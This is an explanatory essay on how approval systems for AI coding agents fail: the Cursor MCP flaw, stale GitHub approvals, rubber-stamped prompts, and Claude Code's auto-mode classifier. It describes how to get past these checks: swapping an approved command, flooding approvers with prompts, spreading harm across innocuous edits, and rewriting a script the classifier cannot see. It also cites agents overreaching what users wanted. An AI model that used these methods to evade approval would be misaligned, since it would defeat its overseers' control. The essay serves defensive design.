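Many users choose very broad patterns. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. It gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter with any arguments, such as `python:*`, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. An interpreter rule permits nearly as much as one that allows any shell command, because the agent can write any program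 and run it through the interpreter.

### A trusted name in Cursor

A flaw in the Cursor editor shows the risk of an approval that stores only a name. A project can contain a configuration file listing the tool servers that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol. Each entry gives a server's name, the command that starts it and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared.

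Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor continued to trust an approved entry by its name, even if its command changed. The researchers, who work at the security firm Check Point, replaced the harmless command in an approved entry with one that gave them access to the machine. Cursor ran the new command without a new approval prompt, and ran it again each time the user opened the project.

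According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, an attacker needed only write access to a branch the developer used, if it contained a server the developer had already approved. Someone who could write files on the developer's machine could also exploit the flaw. The record lists a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and affected versions up to 1.2.4. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), also attributes the flaw to changes in "an already trusted MCP configuration file".

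Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt.

A tool configuration changes rarely, so asking for approval again after any change, even an added space, rarely interrupts the user. Charikov and colleagues mention only changes to the configuration itself, so the fix as they describe it would not detect a change to a script that an approved entry starts.

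### Pull requests that change after approval

Software teams faced this problem before they used agents. On GitHub, a contributor proposes changes in a pull request, a maintainer reviews them, and an automated workflow builds and tests the code. The contributor can usually keep adding commits to the branch after the review.

Some projects use a label such as "safe to test" as the approval. GitHub's *Improper Access Control*, another rule for its CodeQL scanner, shows a workflow meant to run a contributor's code only after a maintainer adds this label. The workflow runs again whenever the contributor pushes a commit, and the label from the earlier review still counts as approval. The workflow also fetches the code by branch name, so it can fetch a commit pushed just after the maintainer added the label instead of the one the maintainer reviewed.

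The recommended version starts only when someone adds a label, and fetches the commit by its hash. CodeQL gives the same fix for workflows that wait for a reviewer to approve a deployment. The hash comes from the event that started the workflow, so it may belong to a commit that arrived while the maintainer was still reading. The maintainer can avoid this by approving a specific hash rather than the pull request.

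A hash also doesn't protect against code that nobody has reviewed. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* covers workflows that have access to a project's secrets while handling pull requests from forks (contributors' own copies of the repository). One example, which the guide marks as insecure, fetches a fork's commit by hash and runs its tests. The hash fixes which version runs, but the workflow starts as soon as the contributor opens the pull request, before anyone has reviewed the code.

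GitHub has since made such workflows harder to write. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for fetching code, blocks them by default from fetching a fork's commits, even by hash. Socket, a software security company, wrote that GitHub would extend this protection to all supported versions on July 16, 2026. CodeQL's corrected example uses version 4, so it should now fail for pull requests from forks unless the workflow turns the protection off. GitHub advises turning it off only if the workflow never executes the fetched code. A team that wants to run a contributor's reviewed code with access to secrets therefore can't follow CodeQL's remedy without going against GitHub's newer advice.

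Workflows that refer to `actions/checkout@v4` get the protection automatically, but somebody has to update workflows that name an exact commit of the action. The same applies to references that name a container image by digest.

#### Dismissing old reviews

GitHub also has an option to record the diff (the set of changed lines) at the moment of approval and dismiss the approval if later commits alter the diff. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, recommends this option in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* because an attacker could otherwise wait for approval and add harmful code just before the merge.

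Comparing new commits with the reviewed ones did not cover everything. GitHub (2023) announced three further changes after finding ways around required reviews:

- A contributor could create the merge on their own computer and include changes that nobody had reviewed. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents match the one it would have created itself.
- Approvals from several pull requests could add up if they pointed to the same commit. Each approval now counts only for its own pull request.
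- The merge base, which is the version the two branches last had in common, could change after a review. GitHub now treats the review as out of date in that case, with exceptions for most cases that introduce no new changes.

Developers dislike losing an approval just because they updated their branch. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, compares the old and new versions of the changes and dismisses approvals only if the diff is different. This avoids repeat reviews, but an identical diff can behave differently when the code around it changes. Suppose a reviewer approves one added line in `deploy.sh` that copies the folder named in `$OUT`. If another commit on the main branch later sets `$OUT` to the folder with customer records, the line will copy those records, but the approval remains because the line hasn't changed.

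### Twelve edits in an hour

Pull requests may wait days for a merge, while agents can change a script every few minutes. Suppose an agent edits `deploy.sh` every five minutes from 10:00 to 10:55 and runs it after each edit. Each version is new, and the developer approves every request:

| Approval stores | Prompts in the hour | Versions that run without review |
|---|---|---|
| The script's name or path | 1 | 11 |
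| The pattern `sh ./deploy.sh *` | 1 | 11, with any arguments |
| The script's hash, as a standing approval | 12 | 0 |
| The script's hash, for one run | 12 | 0 |

If the developer needs two minutes to read each version, approving by hash takes 24 minutes of the hour, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent. The rows for hashes are the same only because each version runs once. If the agent ran every version three times, the standing approval would still need 12 prompts, while one-use approvals would need 36. All 24 extra prompts would be about code the developer had already read.

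A standing approval by hash saves a lot of work for a script that runs often and rarely changes, such as a nightly backup. It doesn't help while an agent is still writing the script, when prompts are most frequent.

### How closely people read prompts

The table assumes that someone reads the script at each prompt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers how often they approve agents' actions without close review. They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions. The largest group they removed was 251 people who finished the survey in less than 13 minutes, although it was designed to take 20 to 30.

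The survey listed seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful about approvals. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%), even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

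Respondents may misremember their habits or describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey did not ask about allowlists, so a respondent who rarely approves prompts at a glance may see few prompts because an allowlist already covers most commands. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the 64% is not an estimate for developers in general.

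Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not accept everything put in front of them.

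A controlled test better shows what people miss. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At twelve prompts an hour, a developer would reach 50 prompts in a little over four hours.

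Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, and developers might check commands more carefully when their own work could be deleted. But the dangerous command was fully visible in the prompt, and one changed line in a long script would be harder to notice.

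As a rough comparison, suppose one of the twelve versions of `deploy.sh` is harmful, with each equally likely, and a developer who reviews that version has a 13.6% chance of noticing. If every version needs approval, the developer has a 13.6% chance of stopping the harmful one. If the approval covers the path, they see only the first version, so the chance is a twelfth of that, or about 1%. Requiring approval for every version is much better, but it still lets the harmful one through about 86% of the time.

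Other experiments also provide evidence against letting people choose broad rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules for an agent, while others decided whether to approve each action. In the first sample of 94 people, the share of overreaching actions blocked, meaning those beyond what the agent should have done, was 25 percentage points lower among the rule writers. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Per-action approval was also unreliable, as participants in that group approved 40% of the overreaching actions that appeared in their prompts.

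Too many prompts can also push people into turning approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. One prompt displayed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine and doesn't show what is in the script. The paper blames excessive and uninformative prompts for users' decisions to allow everything. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

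An attacker can deliberately add to the load. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a flood of requests always got a harmful action past one type of simulated approver when nothing limited the number of prompts. With limits, the flood succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for every design that bound approvals to exact actions.

Asking for approval again after each change is therefore most useful when the file rarely changes for legitimate reasons. If Cursor asks about a change to a tool configuration that had been the same for six months, the prompt itself is a warning because nobody expected a change. But if the developer has already approved eleven edits to `deploy.sh` that morning, an attacker's edit looks like another routine one.

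### Expiry times

Several designs are meant to keep some of the convenience of standing approvals. The simplest is to let them expire. If an approval for the path of `deploy.sh` lasts 15 minutes, the developer answers four prompts instead of twelve during the hour of edits, and eight versions run without review.

Expiry works well against forgotten approvals. Someone who took over a colleague's account could not have used a Cursor approval from the previous year if it had expired after a week. Expiry does not help with changes made before the deadline, including the one at 10:04 in the original example. Even with a very short expiry time, an agent can edit the script and run it immediately.

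When an approval also includes a hash, the hash already detects changes to the script. The expiry time is then useful because someone has to recheck everything else, such as whether `web1` is still a test server.

### Showing only the difference

A system can require approval for every new version but show only what changed since the last approved one. If reading a few changed lines takes 20 seconds, the developer still gets twelve prompts during the hour of edits but spends under six minutes on them instead of 24.

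Some evidence suggests that better prompts lead to better decisions. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 33% when they also had a chronological log, and 24% with the paper's display. The difference between the log and the paper's display could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs when reviewing code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, though these developers may be more careful in general. Neither study tested a prompt that shows how a script has changed.

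This method can miss harm that builds up over several edits. At 10:10 the agent adds a variable that names a temporary folder. At 10:30 it adds a line that deletes whichever folder the variable names, and at 10:50 it changes the variable to the live site's folder. Each difference is one line and has an innocent explanation. To catch this, the prompt could show all the changes since the developer last read the full script, but by the end of the hour that might be most of the file. A prompt that compares only `deploy.sh` also leaves out changes to `settings.sh`.

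### Old versions with approved hashes

A standing approval by hash covers only text that someone approved, but that can include versions the developer no longer wants. By 11:00 the developer has approved twelve versions of `deploy.sh`. Suppose the 10:15 version turns out to delete the site's images. The agent, or anyone else who can write to the file, can restore that version and run it without a prompt, just as an attacker can bring back an old script with a valid signature. The system can prevent this by canceling the previous approval whenever the developer approves a new version. A team that needs several versions at once could keep a short list of approved versions and remove faulty ones by hand.

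### Automatic review of changes

The remaining option is for software to check each action and involve the user only when something looks wrong. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Auto mode also sets aside standing rules such as `python:*`, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier.

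Like a careless standing approval, the classifier can let a user's consent to one action cover a similar one. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, for example because the user had approved a similar action before.

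According to the same post, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it can miss changes to a script. If the agent writes a harmful `deploy.sh` and then runs it, the script's text appears in the tool calls, and Anthropic says the classifier evaluates it. If a colleague or another program rewrites the file at 10:04, no tool call contains the new text, and the classifier would judge `sh ./deploy.sh` using outdated information. Later versions give the classifier more context, such as the state of the repository, but Anthropic does not mention comparing the script's contents. An automatic reviewer therefore needs a hash check as much as a person does.

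Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users may approve the same thing many times out of habit or fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they advise that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A product that offers a standing approval after the tenth click may be offering it to a user who has stopped reading the requests.

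For the hour of edits, a team could use both kinds of approval. A standing approval for the script's path could cover the agent's trial runs, as long as they take place in a container that can reach only the test server. When the script is ready, the developer reads it in full and gives a one-use approval, bound to its hash, for the live site. The developer sees two prompts in the hour, and the eleven unread versions never get access to the live server.
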